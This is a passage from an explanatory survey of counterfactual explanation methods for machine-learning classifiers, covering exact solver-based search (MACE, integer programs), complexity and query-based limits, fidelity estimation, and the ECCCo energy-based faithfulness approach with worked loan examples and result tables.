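*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which writes the classifier as a logical formula. For a ReLU with input *z*, the formula states that either *z* is at least 0 and the output equals *z*, or *z* is negative and the output is 0. MACE adds the requirements that the decision flips and that the distance from the original input is at most δ. It then uses a standard logic solver to check whether any input satisfies the whole formula.

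Each answer narrows the range in which the smallest distance can lie. Suppose the loan applicant's distance is the sum of her absolute changes, and the search starts with a range from 0 to 3:

| Is there a counterfactual within this distance? | Solver's answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | yes | 0 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 | no | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 1.125 | yes | 0.75 to 1.125 |
| 0.9375 | no | 0.9375 to 1.125 |
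| 1.03125 | yes | 0.9375 to 1.03125 |
| 0.984375 | no | 0.984375 to 1.03125 |

After six questions, the applicant has a counterfactual whose changes total at most $10,313, and a proof that no counterfactual has changes totaling $9,844 or less. Each further question halves the gap. On MACE's scale, where distances run from 0 to 1, ten questions locate the minimum distance to within 0.001, and seventeen to within 0.00001. The search therefore needs few questions, but the solver can take hours to answer one.

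Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 people from each of three data sets. Their neural network had two hidden layers of ten units. The table gives the average time per person in seconds, for an accuracy of 0.001 and a distance based on the sum of absolute changes.

| Classifier | Income (Adult) | Credit card default (Credit) | Recidivism (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.6 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
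| Decision tree | 9.6 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Random forest | 55.8 | 40.8 | 10.8 |
| Neural network | 34,101 | 3,304 | 180 |

MACE took about nine and a half hours per person for the network on the income data. Karimi and colleagues write that it needs between one minute and three hours for the network, but their averages go up to 44,470 seconds, or more than twelve hours, at the highest accuracy. The times also varied greatly from person to person.

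For the network, the only method compared with MACE was a simple one that picks the closest person in the data set who received the other decision. MACE's counterfactuals were on average 92% closer on the income data and 85% closer on the credit data, but only 3% closer on the recidivism data. The recidivism data have just five features, so they probably already contain someone very similar to almost everyone. The comparison doesn't measure how far a gradient search would have been from the optimum.

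Another of their experiments shows why the distance matters for fidelity. For a random forest on the income data, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, 92% of counterfactuals picked from the data set changed the person's age, but only 20% of MACE's did. Anyone judging the forest by the first figure would greatly overestimate its dependence on age. For the people in MACE's 20%, forbidding a change of age roughly doubled the distance to the nearest counterfactual, so the forest did depend on age in their cases.

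### Integer programs for ReLU networks

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, made exact search much faster by turning the network into a mixed-integer program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a switch *t* that can only be 0 or 1. If *l* and *u* are known lower and upper bounds on *z*, the unit's output *a* has to satisfy

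*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *z*, *a* ≤ *u*·*t*, and *a* ≤ *z* − *l*·(1 − *t*).

These constraints force *a* to be 0 when *t* = 0 and to equal *z* when *t* = 1. The encoding is exact for any correct bounds, but tight bounds greatly reduce the computation, because a unit whose *z* can't change sign needs no switch.

For this reason, Mohammadi and colleagues start with a very small distance, double it until a counterfactual appears, and then bisect. In the loan example, if the total change is below 1, savings stay below $10,000 and the ReLU must be off. The score is then *x*₁ − 3, which is negative for every income within reach. The solver can therefore rule out a counterfactual at any distance below 1 without considering the case where the ReLU is on.

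Tight bounds are harder to get for deeper networks. Suppose two units compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and −*x*₁ − *x*₂, ignoring the ReLUs for simplicity, and the next layer adds them. The result is always 0. But if each input ranges from −1 to 2, bounding the units separately gives −2 to 4 for the first and −4 to 2 for the second, and adding those bounds gives −6 to 6 for the sum. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid much of this slack by solving small linear problems for the highest and lowest value of every unit, with the earlier layers included as constraints.

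On a network with two hidden layers of ten units, their programs were significantly faster than MACE. They also handled Euclidean distance on the income and credit data, which MACE could not. They were faster than DiCE's gradient search too, and found closer counterfactuals, though part of the difference in distance may come from the overshoot that DiCE's hinge loss causes rather than from gradient search itself.

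The speed advantage disappeared as the networks grew. DiCE scaled better on the larger data sets, although its counterfactuals were still much farther away. Numerical errors also began to undermine the guarantee. In tests with deeper networks on the recidivism data, two versions of the integer program returned valid counterfactuals for 99.1% and 93.7% of people instead of the theoretical 100%, compared with 96.4% for DiCE. Such failures are worse for an exact method than for a heuristic, because if the solver overlooks a counterfactual, its proof that nothing nearer exists is false. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest using one version of the program to check the other.

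These experiments date from 2020 and used data with at most 51 input variables. Gradient search is still far more common. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026), most methods for finding counterfactuals are heuristics that can't guarantee the best result.

### Easy and hard classifiers

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a "yes" can be verified in polynomial time, given the right evidence. The question "Can changing at most *k* features flip this decision?" is in NP for any ordinary classifier, because the counterfactual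 serves as the evidence and can be verified by running the classifier once.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Researchers generally believe they are different.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows for which classifiers it is hard to decide whether changing at most *k* yes/no features can change the output. This is easy for a perceptron, a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The network from Craven's thesis is a perceptron with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and an output that switches on above 9. Suppose only the fifth input is true, so the sum is −4. Switching on the first input adds 6, and switching on the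 second or third, or switching off the fifth, adds 4. The two largest gains bring the sum to 6, and the three largest bring it to 10. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes three inputs, and finding it takes little more than sorting the weights.

Exact search is also easy for decision trees. Each leaf with the other decision has one path leading to it, and the number of tests on that path that the input fails is the number of changes needed. The smallest of these counts is the answer.

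For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-complete, even with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues prove this by reduction, rewriting a known NP-complete problem, vertex cover, as a counterfactual search. Vertex cover asks for a small set of points in a diagram such that every line has at least one end in the set. A network with one hidden layer can illustrate the reduction. Each point *i* gets a yes/no feature *x*ᵢ for whether it is selected, and the line between points *i* and *j* gets a unit max(0, 1 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ), which is 1 if neither end is selected and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" only if all these units are 0. If the original input selects nothing, its nearest counterfactual is the smallest set that touches every line. An algorithm that always found nearest counterfactuals quickly would therefore solve vertex cover quickly.

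Checking that a proposed counterfactual is the nearest one is also hard. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) consider classifiers written as logical formulas with yes/no features. Checking that an input flips the decision takes time proportional to the number of features, but checking that it is the nearest such input is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" is quick to verify. A single nearer input that flips the decision proves the "no", while a "yes" has no such short proof unless NP and co-NP are equal.

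These results all concern the worst case. Artelt and colleagues list the problem as NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for sums of decision trees, which include random forests. Yet MACE took under two minutes on average to explain the random forests it was tested on. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case and call for one that identifies what makes a model hard to interpret in practice.

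### Why approximation can be hard too

When the nearest counterfactual is too hard to compute, one might accept a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be nearly as close. An algorithm has approximation factor *c* if the counterfactual it returns is never more than *c* times as far from the input as the nearest one. With a factor of 2, for instance, an applicant who needs $10,000 more income would never be told to increase it by more than $20,000.

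Artelt and colleagues study the version of the problem that minimizes Wachter's objective, the squared error of the network's output plus a weighted penalty for changing the input. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^*p*(*n*) of the minimum for ReLU networks with *n* nodes and one hidden layer, for any polynomial *p*. This rules out even extremely weak guarantees, since the factor is already about a million for a network with 20 nodes and *p*(*n*) = *n*.

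The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has a number of yes/no variables and a list of clauses, each with three conditions of which at least one must hold. One clause might be "*v*₁ is false, or *v*₂ is true, or *v*₃ is false". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies all the clauses at once. Artelt and colleagues turn the puzzle into a network as follows:

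1. Each variable gets two inputs, one for "true" and one for "false". All inputs start at 0.
2. Each clause gets a hidden unit that outputs 0 if the clause holds and a huge number *M* if it doesn't.
3. Each variable gets a hidden unit that outputs *M* if its "true" and "false" inputs are both 1.
4. The network adds up the hidden units, and the target output is 0.

The output is 0 if the inputs describe a solution to the puzzle, and at least *M* otherwise. Artelt and colleagues choose *M* large enough that any algorithm accurate to within the permitted factor must return a solution if one exists. With three variables there are six inputs, so if the score is the number of inputs changed, a solution scores at most 6. A result within a factor of 2²⁰ of that scores at most about 6.29 million. They set *M* to the square root of this limit plus 1, or about 2,509, so the squared error from a single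 broken clause exceeds the limit. A fast algorithm with this guarantee would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This proof relies on the difficulty of finding any valid counterfactual at all, but real users often have one already. A lender can look up an approved applicant in its records and then search for a smaller change. The exponential factor can't apply to that search when all features are yes/no and distance is the number of features changed. Every counterfactual changes between one and all *d* features, so any valid counterfactual is at most *d* times as far away as the nearest one.

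Artelt and colleagues cite a weaker result for the distance itself, by Weng and others (2018). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much better than the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, which is about 7 for a network with 1,000 neurons. With a factor of 7, someone could be told to find up to seven times as much extra money as they need.

The new theorems also cover only yes/no inputs, and the problem can be easier with continuous ones. In the vertex cover network with three points, all joined to one another, two points must be selected if the features are yes/no. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, setting each to 0.5 is enough, for a total change of 1.5, and a linear program finds such solutions quickly even for large diagrams. Artelt and colleagues list a similar contrast for nearest-neighbour classifiers, where finding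 the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete for binary inputs but in P for continuous inputs with Euclidean distance.

Continuous inputs don't make ReLU networks easy in general, though. In the vertex cover example, adding two ReLUs per feature can penalise every value strictly between 0 and 1, so only 0 and 1 remain valid and the problem is as hard as before. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and others that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Artelt and colleagues still describe continuous features as largely unexplored in this literature. For many gradient methods, nobody knows how close their results come to the optimum.

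They conclude that it may be reasonable to stop searching for the best counterfactual and aim for one with useful properties. This is sensible advice for an applicant who wants a workable plan, but given Freiesleben's point about unnecessary changes, it is less helpful to someone using the counterfactual as evidence about the model.

### What queries cannot exclude

The hardness results assume that the algorithm can read the whole network. The weights determine whether a nearer counterfactual exists, though proving that none does may take a very long time. A black-box method can't read the weights, so it is limited by the number of inputs it can try.

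Searching one feature at a time, as CLEAR does for its b-perturbations, takes only 8 × 20 = 160 queries for eight features with 20 values each. Trying every combination takes 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, which would take almost ten months at a thousand queries per second. A ninth feature would multiply this by 20. If the features are continuous, even the complete grid could miss places where the decision flips between grid points. Full enumeration is an option only when there are few features with few possible values, as in some tests of language models.

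Even for yes/no features, where the number of inputs is finite, finding the nearest counterfactual can take many queries, however they are chosen. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) proves this for monotone classifiers, in which switching a feature on can never turn a "yes" into a "no". In its construction, the nearest counterfactual changes one hidden combination of Δ features out of *S*, and each query can rule out at most one combination. After *q* queries, the chance of identifying the right combination is at most (*q* + 1) divided by the number of combinations. If the counterfactual changes 5 features out of 20, there are 15,504 combinations, so an algorithm needs at least 7,751 queries to succeed half the time.

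Random sampling replaces proof with a statistical bound, like the one for sufficiency. If 3,000 independent random inputs produce no flip, we can say with 95% confidence that flips fill at most about 0.1% of the region, because the chance that every input would miss a share that large is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bound never reaches zero. Suppose the loan classifier also approved applications in a square $100 wide in both income and savings, somewhere within a distance of 1 of the applicant. The square would fill about 0.003% of the disc, and 3,000 random queries would miss it 91% of the time.

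In many dimensions, evenly spread samples also rarely include the inputs closest to the original. Of 3,000 random points in a twenty-dimensional ball around the original, on average only two or three lie within 70% of the radius. The chance that a given point lies within half the radius is about one in a million. So even if no sampled point changes the prediction, the user learns almost nothing about the closest inputs. Growing Spheres reduces this problem by sampling thin shells separately, but each shell needs its own samples, which still leave gaps.

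Queries can prove that no counterfactual exists within a given distance if the user knows enough about the classifier. The loan score changes by at most √5 (about 2.24) per unit of distance. A user who knew this could conclude from the applicant's score of −1 that there is no approval within 1/√5 (about 0.45) of her position. A finite number of further queries could extend the proof to any distance less than 1. But someone with only black-box access would have to take the √5 limit on trust, and would need to see the score, not just the decision.

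### Estimating fidelity from samples

Dasgupta and colleagues work out how many samples are needed to estimate fidelity. Besides sufficiency, they define *consistency*, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also have the same predicted class. With only two classes, valid counterfactuals are always consistent, because two inputs with the same counterfactual must both be classified opposite to it. Sufficiency, which tests whether inputs nearer than the counterfactual keep the original decision, is the more demanding measure in this case.

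For each input in a sample, the estimator finds the other sampled inputs to which the same explanation applies and calculates the share that have the same predicted class. The estimate is the average of these shares. An explanation that applies to no other sampled input counts as zero, so a faithful method looks unfaithful if the sample is too small.

They demonstrated this with decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true value of both measures was 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. In a test on film reviews, one explanation highlighted every word of each review. It was perfectly faithful by definition, but its estimated fidelity was 0 because no two reviews were the same.

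Counterfactuals on continuous data have the same problem. One remedy is to group similar explanations, for example by recording only whether each feature goes up or down. On the income data, grouping raised the estimated consistency of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, from 0.02 to between 0.11 and 0.95, depending on how coarse the groups were. These higher figures apply only to the coarser explanation, since "more income would help" can be faithful even when "$10,000 more income would be enough" is false.

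For a single counterfactual, one can instead count flips among the inputs inside its ball, but real data may rarely fall there. If only one applicant in a hundred is closer to *x* than the counterfactual is, a sample of 3,000 applicants puts about 30 inside the ball. If none of those 30 flips, the 95% upper bound on the share that flips is about 10%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were inside. A 0.1% bound would require about 300,000 applicants.

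The choice of population can also change which method seems more faithful. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners and compared four kinds of explanation. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885).

### Requirements that cannot be met together

Some limits remain however much computing time or sampling a method uses. Amgoud and Cooper set out nine axioms for methods that explain classifiers with finitely many inputs, and prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of them for every classifier and input. Two of the axioms concern validity. *Weak validity* requires that the proposed new values flip the decision for the person being considered, with everything else unchanged. *Strong validity* requires that nobody with those values gets the original decision.

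In the loan example, an income of $30,000 is strongly valid because the lender approves everyone who earns that much. Savings of $15,000 are only weakly valid because they would get this applicant a loan, but the lender would refuse someone with the same savings and an income of $10,000.

Strong validity is more informative than weak validity, but a method can't always provide it. Suppose another lender considers only whether people have a mortgage and whether they have a car loan, and approves those who have exactly one of the two. An applicant with neither is refused. "If you had a mortgage, you would be approved" is true for her but not for everyone with a mortgage, since some also have a car loan. The same problem arises if she gets a car loan instead, and she would still be refused if she had both. No set of new values guarantees approval for everyone who has them. A method must therefore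 sometimes give no explanation, provide only weak validity, or include values the applicant already has, as in "a mortgage and no car loan".

Amgoud and Cooper show that their axioms distinguish five types of counterfactual. They also show that nearly all existing methods, including every method that looks for the nearest input under some distance, produce the type that is only weakly valid. Even an exact search therefore guarantees nothing about the model's predictions for other applicants who share the proposed values.

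Another of the five types names the part of the present input where any change would change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer such explanations because they are short, though they cite general research on explanation and did not test this with users. Often no such explanation exists. The loan applicant's income of $20,000 is not one, for example, because the lender would also refuse her at $25,000.

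## ECCCo: fidelity to what the model has learned about the data

An exact search can prove which valid counterfactual is nearest, but it can't show whether that counterfactual is typical of what the classifier has learned. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) argues that validity is too weak a standard because very different counterfactuals can all meet it. Its method, ECCCo, looks for counterfactuals that match what the classifier has learned about the target class.

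### One 9 and three different 7s

Altmeyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it recognised over 90% of the test digits. They used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. Wachter's gradient search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and others, which alters the most influential pixels until the network is confident, returned an image that looks like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches inside a generative model, returned an image much more like a real 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

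All three counterfactuals are valid, so they can't be ranked by validity. Altmeyer and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement with the classifier's predictions, so by that definition every valid counterfactual has full fidelity. They use "faithfulness" for a stricter property, consistency with what the model has learned about the data.

The three images are consistent with one another, since the network labels each of them a 7. But a valid counterfactual may still be atypical of the inputs that the network associates with a 7.

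### REVISE and its generative model

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, designed REVISE to give people advice they could realistically follow. Ideally, it would return the nearest input that gets the desired decision and is also reasonably likely under the true distribution of the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so they train a generative model on the classifier's training data, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers *z*, and a decoder *G*, which turns such a list back into a realistic input. The search has three steps:

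1. Encode the original input *x* as *z*.
2. Change *z* by gradient descent to reduce loss(*f*(*G*(*z*)), target) + λ·*d*(*x*, *G*(*z*)).
3. Stop when the classifier gives *G*(*z*) the desired class, and return *G*(*z*).

The decoder generates every candidate, so the results are about as realistic as it can make them. *Clarity* (2022) describes REVISE's images as generally better and less noisy than those found by searching over pixels, though some are still unrealistic.

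Tabular results can be unrealistic too. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, a neural network predicted that a credit card client would default. The client's largest bill in the past six months was 2,240 and the latest bill was 2,050. REVISE lowered the largest bill to about 1,549 but left the latest at about 2,060. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction, since the latest bill now exceeds the largest. REVISE also reduced the latest payment from 80 to 0, which is an implausible way to avoid default.

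Altmeyer and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies even when the decoder works perfectly. REVISE's counterfactuals depend on both the classifier and the generative model, so their realism may come from the generative model.

This can mislead. Suppose that in the loan example, every extra $10,000 of income in the lender's data comes with an extra $10,000 of savings, and the decoder has learned this pattern as *G*(*z*) = (2 + *z*, *z*). REVISE can then only move the applicant at (2, 0) along that line. It reaches the decision boundary at (3, 1), an income of $30,000 and savings of $10,000. But this lender's classifier ignores savings up to $10,000, so the change in savings comes entirely from the decoder. REVISE would give her the same counterfactual if the lender ignored income and required $10,000 of savings.

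### The distribution implied by a classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual *x′* for the target class *y*⁺ plausible if it is a draw from *p*(*x* | *y*⁺), the true distribution of inputs in that class. They call it faithful if it is a draw from *p*_θ(*x* | *y*⁺), the distribution that the classifier implies for that class, where θ stands for the network's weights.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to interpret an ordinary classifier as also defining a distribution of inputs. For each class *y*, the network computes a number *f*_y(*x*), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities by dividing each exp(*f*_y(*x*)) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. If we instead treat exp(*f*_y(*x*)) as proportional to the likelihood of the input *x* within class *y*,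 the classifier implies a distribution of inputs for each class. The energy of an input is its negative logit, *E*(*x* | *y*) = −*f*_y(*x*), so inputs with lower energy are more likely within that class.

To draw samples, Altmeyer and colleagues start from random inputs and repeat the update

*x*ⱼ₊₁ = *x*ⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇ₓ*E*(*x*ⱼ | *y*⁺) + ε*r*ⱼ,

where ∇ₓ*E* is the gradient of the energy, ε sets the step size and *r*ⱼ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The gradient moves the input towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from simply settling at the lowest point. The formula printed in the ECCCo paper leaves out the gradient sign, but Grathwohl and colleagues give the correct form.

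The *unfaithfulness* of a counterfactual is its average distance from these samples, and its *implausibility* is its average distance from real examples of the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues use Euclidean distance for tabular data and a measure of structural dissimilarity for images.

The ECCCo experiments set the step size and the noise separately, a common shortcut that speeds up sampling but biases it. For the step size used, the formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 1.41, but the experiments used 0.01. With so little noise, the procedure is close to plain gradient descent. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that descent without noise finds the peaks of the implied distribution, which needn't be typical of it.

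A point can also have a low average distance to a distribution without being a likely draw from it. Suppose the target class forms a ring of radius 1. A point on the ring is on average 1.27 away from the rest of the ring, while the centre is exactly 1 away from all of it. The centre would therefore score better than any real member of the class.

### The ECCCo objective

ECCCo stands for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It starts from the original input and uses gradient descent to minimise

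loss(*f*(*x′*), *y*⁺) + λ₁*d*(*x*, *x′*) + λ₂*E*(*x′* | *y*⁺) + λ₃Ω(*x′*).

The first two terms play the same role as in Wachter's search. The energy term favours inputs that are likely under the classifier's implied distribution. The search can compute the counterfactual's energy directly, so it doesn't need samples. Altmeyer and colleagues draw samples only to measure unfaithfulness afterwards.

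The term Ω penalises uncertain predictions using conformal prediction, which replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that is larger when the classifier is less sure. Suppose we want the set to include the true class 90% of the time, and the network gives the true class a probability of at least 0.2 for 90% of a held-out sample. The set for a new input then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. An input with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has one class in its set, and an input with 0.6 and 0.4 has two. Ω is the amount by which the set's size exceeds an allowed size of 0 or 1, smoothed so that it has a gradient. The 90% guarantee applies to new inputs from the same source as the held-out sample, so it doesn't cover inputs that the search generates.

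The energy term can push a counterfactual much too far. On their tabular data, Altmeyer and colleagues gave distance and energy equal weights of 0.1. Suppose the loan score *s* is the approval logit and *d* is the sum of the absolute changes. Each extra $10,000 of income then adds 0.1 to the distance penalty and subtracts 0.1 from the energy term. These changes cancel, but the classification loss still falls, so the search would keep raising the applicant's income until it ran out of steps. Altmeyer and colleagues noticed that ECCCo sometimes overshoots, and for one data set they added a penalty on the squared energy.

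A variant called ECCCo+ uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, and searches only along those. This tends to make the counterfactuals more plausible, as REVISE's decoder does, but restricts the search in a much simpler way.

### Results on housing data and digits

The experiments cover eight data sets and several kinds of network, including ensembles, which average the predictions of five networks. Some of the networks are joint energy models (JEMs). A JEM is trained to classify inputs and also to give real inputs low energy and sampled inputs high energy. The second task lowers accuracy somewhat. Grathwohl and colleagues, who introduced JEMs, trained one on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network, but it could also generate recognisable images.

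If ECCCo works as intended, its counterfactuals should be realistic for JEMs and less so for ordinary networks. The table gives averages over valid counterfactuals on the California Housing data; lower is better.

| Method | Ordinary ensemble: unfaithfulness | Ordinary ensemble: implausibility | JEM ensemble: unfaithfulness | JEM ensemble: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
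| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is about 9% lower than Wachter's, but its implausibility is 72% higher. Altmeyer and colleagues would expect this result from a model that has learned an unrealistic picture of the data. For the JEM ensemble, ECCCo's implausibility drops to 0.69. REVISE's implausibility is almost the same for both ensembles (0.58 and 0.59), which is good evidence for the objection that the realism of its counterfactuals comes from the generative model.

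REVISE still matches ECCCo on unfaithfulness for the JEM ensemble, presumably because the distribution implied by the classifier is now closer to the real one. With JEM ensembles on two credit data sets, REVISE had lower unfaithfulness than ECCCo (1.05 against 1.29 and 3.41 against 3.72). However, those averages include invalid counterfactuals, and only 60% and 39% of REVISE's counterfactuals were valid.

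Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals "if and only if" the model has learned plausible explanations. The housing results fit this claim, but comparing a few kinds of network can't establish it in general.

ECCCo's counterfactuals are also much farther from the original input. For the ordinary ensemble, the absolute changes sum to 4.77 on average, compared with 1.05 for Wachter's search. ECCCo is therefore a poor choice for finding the smallest sufficient change.

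Nearly all of the gain in faithfulness comes from the energy term. Removing the conformal penalty raises unfaithfulness for the ordinary ensemble from 3.69 to 3.70, while removing the energy term raises it to 4.03, almost the same as for Wachter's search. The difference of 0.01 is far smaller than the variation between runs, although Altmeyer and colleagues say that reducing uncertainty plays an important role in faithfulness. Their later work drops the conformal penalty.

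On MNIST, the methods differ very little in unfaithfulness. For an ordinary network, ECCCo scores 0.243, Wachter's search 0.247 and REVISE 0.248. ECCCo's advantage is larger than the variation between runs, but it is only about 2%. Wachter's search and REVISE score almost the same, even though their results on this kind of network motivated the measure. In the opening demonstration, Wachter's result looked like a 9 and REVISE's like a 7.

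The implausibility scores for digits don't always match what people see either. REVISE scores 0.301 and ECCCo+ 0.306, yet Altmeyer and colleagues judged ECCCo+'s images much better by eye. They add that REVISE's images improved with larger search steps, so the comparison may understate what REVISE can do.

### Does an ordinary classifier imply a distribution?

ECCCo has an advantage on the unfaithfulness score by design, because it searches for low-energy inputs and the score measures distance from samples that also have low energy. Its good results therefore show that the search works, but not that energy is the right way to define faithfulness. Researchers working on image classifiers have used a second classifier as a separate test.

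ECCCo's counterfactuals aren't always the more faithful ones, though. On an artificial data set of two concentric circles, with an ordinary network, REVISE's valid counterfactuals had an unfaithfulness of 0.01 and ECCCo's had 0.71. Unfaithfulness can be as low as 0.01 only if the samples are nearly identical, so the sampler seems to have found a single peak of the implied distribution.

More fundamentally, the classifier's predictions don't determine the energy. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding any function *g*(*x*) to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax cancels it out. But it does change the energy and its gradient. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions for every input and still imply completely different distributions.

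Suppose the loan classifier has a logit of *s* for approval and 0 for refusal. The approval energy is then −*s*, which falls forever as income rises, so the implied distribution doesn't exist unless something limits the features. Now subtract from both logits the squared distance to some reference applicant. All the probabilities stay the same, but the approval energy has a lowest point, and its position depends on the reference applicant:

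| Reference applicant | Input with the lowest approval energy | Its distance from the nearest counterfactual, (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Income $50,000, no savings | Income $55,000, no savings | 2.5 |
| No income, savings $50,000 | Income $5,000, savings $60,000 | 6.5 |

If the samples gather at the lowest point, the counterfactual at (3, 0) has an unfaithfulness of 2.5 for one network and 6.5 for the other. Yet both networks would make the same decision about every applicant, with the same confidence.

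*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that altering an image classifier in this way strongly distorted heatmaps based on its logits but left its outputs unchanged. Ordinary training does not prevent such shifts. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) explains that softmax removes them, so training does not push a classifier to relate them to the features of an image.

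One could reply that faithfulness is meant to cover everything a model has learned, including things that don't affect its predictions. Networks also don't usually acquire arbitrary shifts. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the gradients of ordinary classifiers look meaningful because the implied distribution may come to resemble the real one during training, even though nobody aims for it. When they trained networks on the CIFAR-100 photographs to bring the two distributions closer, the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations. Pushing the distributions apart had the opposite effect. This supports a link between how similar the distributions are and how meaningful the gradients look, but the idea that ordinary training brings the distributions closer is still a conjecture.

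The housing results suggest that the ordinary ensemble's samples don't look much like real data. Wachter's counterfactuals for this ensemble are on average 4.04 from the samples but only 1.13 from real examples, so the samples must be at least 2.9 from the real examples on average.

The definition makes most sense for JEMs, because their training penalises a shift that makes real inputs less likely. For other networks, a high unfaithfulness score could mean that the counterfactual is atypical of what the network has learned, or only that the network never learned a sensible distribution of inputs.

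The definition also doesn't depend on the original input. A 7 drawn from the implied distribution would be perfectly faithful even if it had nothing in common with the 9 being explained. Only the distance term in ECCCo's objective keeps the counterfactual close to the original input.

Measuring unfaithfulness requires gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees or any classifier that outsiders can only query. Altmeyer and colleagues note that other search methods could use ECCCo's penalties without gradients, but they have not tested this.

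### Counterfactual training

If a classifier has learned an unrealistic picture of the data, no method can make its counterfactuals both faithful and plausible. Counterfactual training changes the classifier instead. This is the 2026 method, already mentioned for its use of adversarial examples, in which Altmeyer and colleagues run gradient searches while the network is still learning. They choose each search's target class at random, pair the resulting counterfactual *x′* with a real example *x*⁺ of that class, and adjust the network's weights to minimise

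classification loss + λ_div[*E*(*x*⁺ | *y*⁺) − *E*(*x′* | *y*⁺)] + λ_adv(adversarial loss) + λ_reg(squared energies).

The part in square brackets lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of counterfactuals. This makes the next search less likely to end at the same unrealistic inputs as the last one. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel out. JEM training works in much the same way, but uses noisy samples instead of counterfactuals. The penalty on squared energies keeps the training stable.

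The method can also make a classifier less dependent on features that people can't change, such as age. Before comparing a pair, it copies the counterfactual's age into the real example, so age differences don't count and the network learns what is realistic from the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and under certain assumptions about the data, this lowers sensitivity to age relative to features that can change.

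They compared the result with conventionally trained networks on nine data sets, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. The first four data sets in the table are artificial. The last column compares the distance to a valid counterfactual when some features, such as age, must stay fixed.

| Data set | Change in implausibility | Share of valid counterfactuals, before and after | Change in distance with fixed features |
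|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | −59% | 51%, 100% | −43% |
| Separate clusters | −26% | 100%, 100% | −16% |
| Half-moons | −20% | 100%, 100% | −5% |
| Overlapping clusters | +2% (not significant) | 98%, 86% | −41% |
| California Housing | −11% | 100%, 100% | −44% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | 100%, 94% | −66% |
| Credit card default | −10% | 100%, 72% | +18% |
| Income (Adult) | −0.2% (not significant) | 99%, 68% | −4% (not significant) |
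| MNIST | −6% | 100%, 100% | +35% |

The gains are large on three of the artificial data sets but modest on real data, at around 10% for most of the tabular data sets. Altmeyer and colleagues also report that implausibility fell by up to 90%. That figure is for the circles data set, on a second measure that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the real data, and the values before and after both round to zero.

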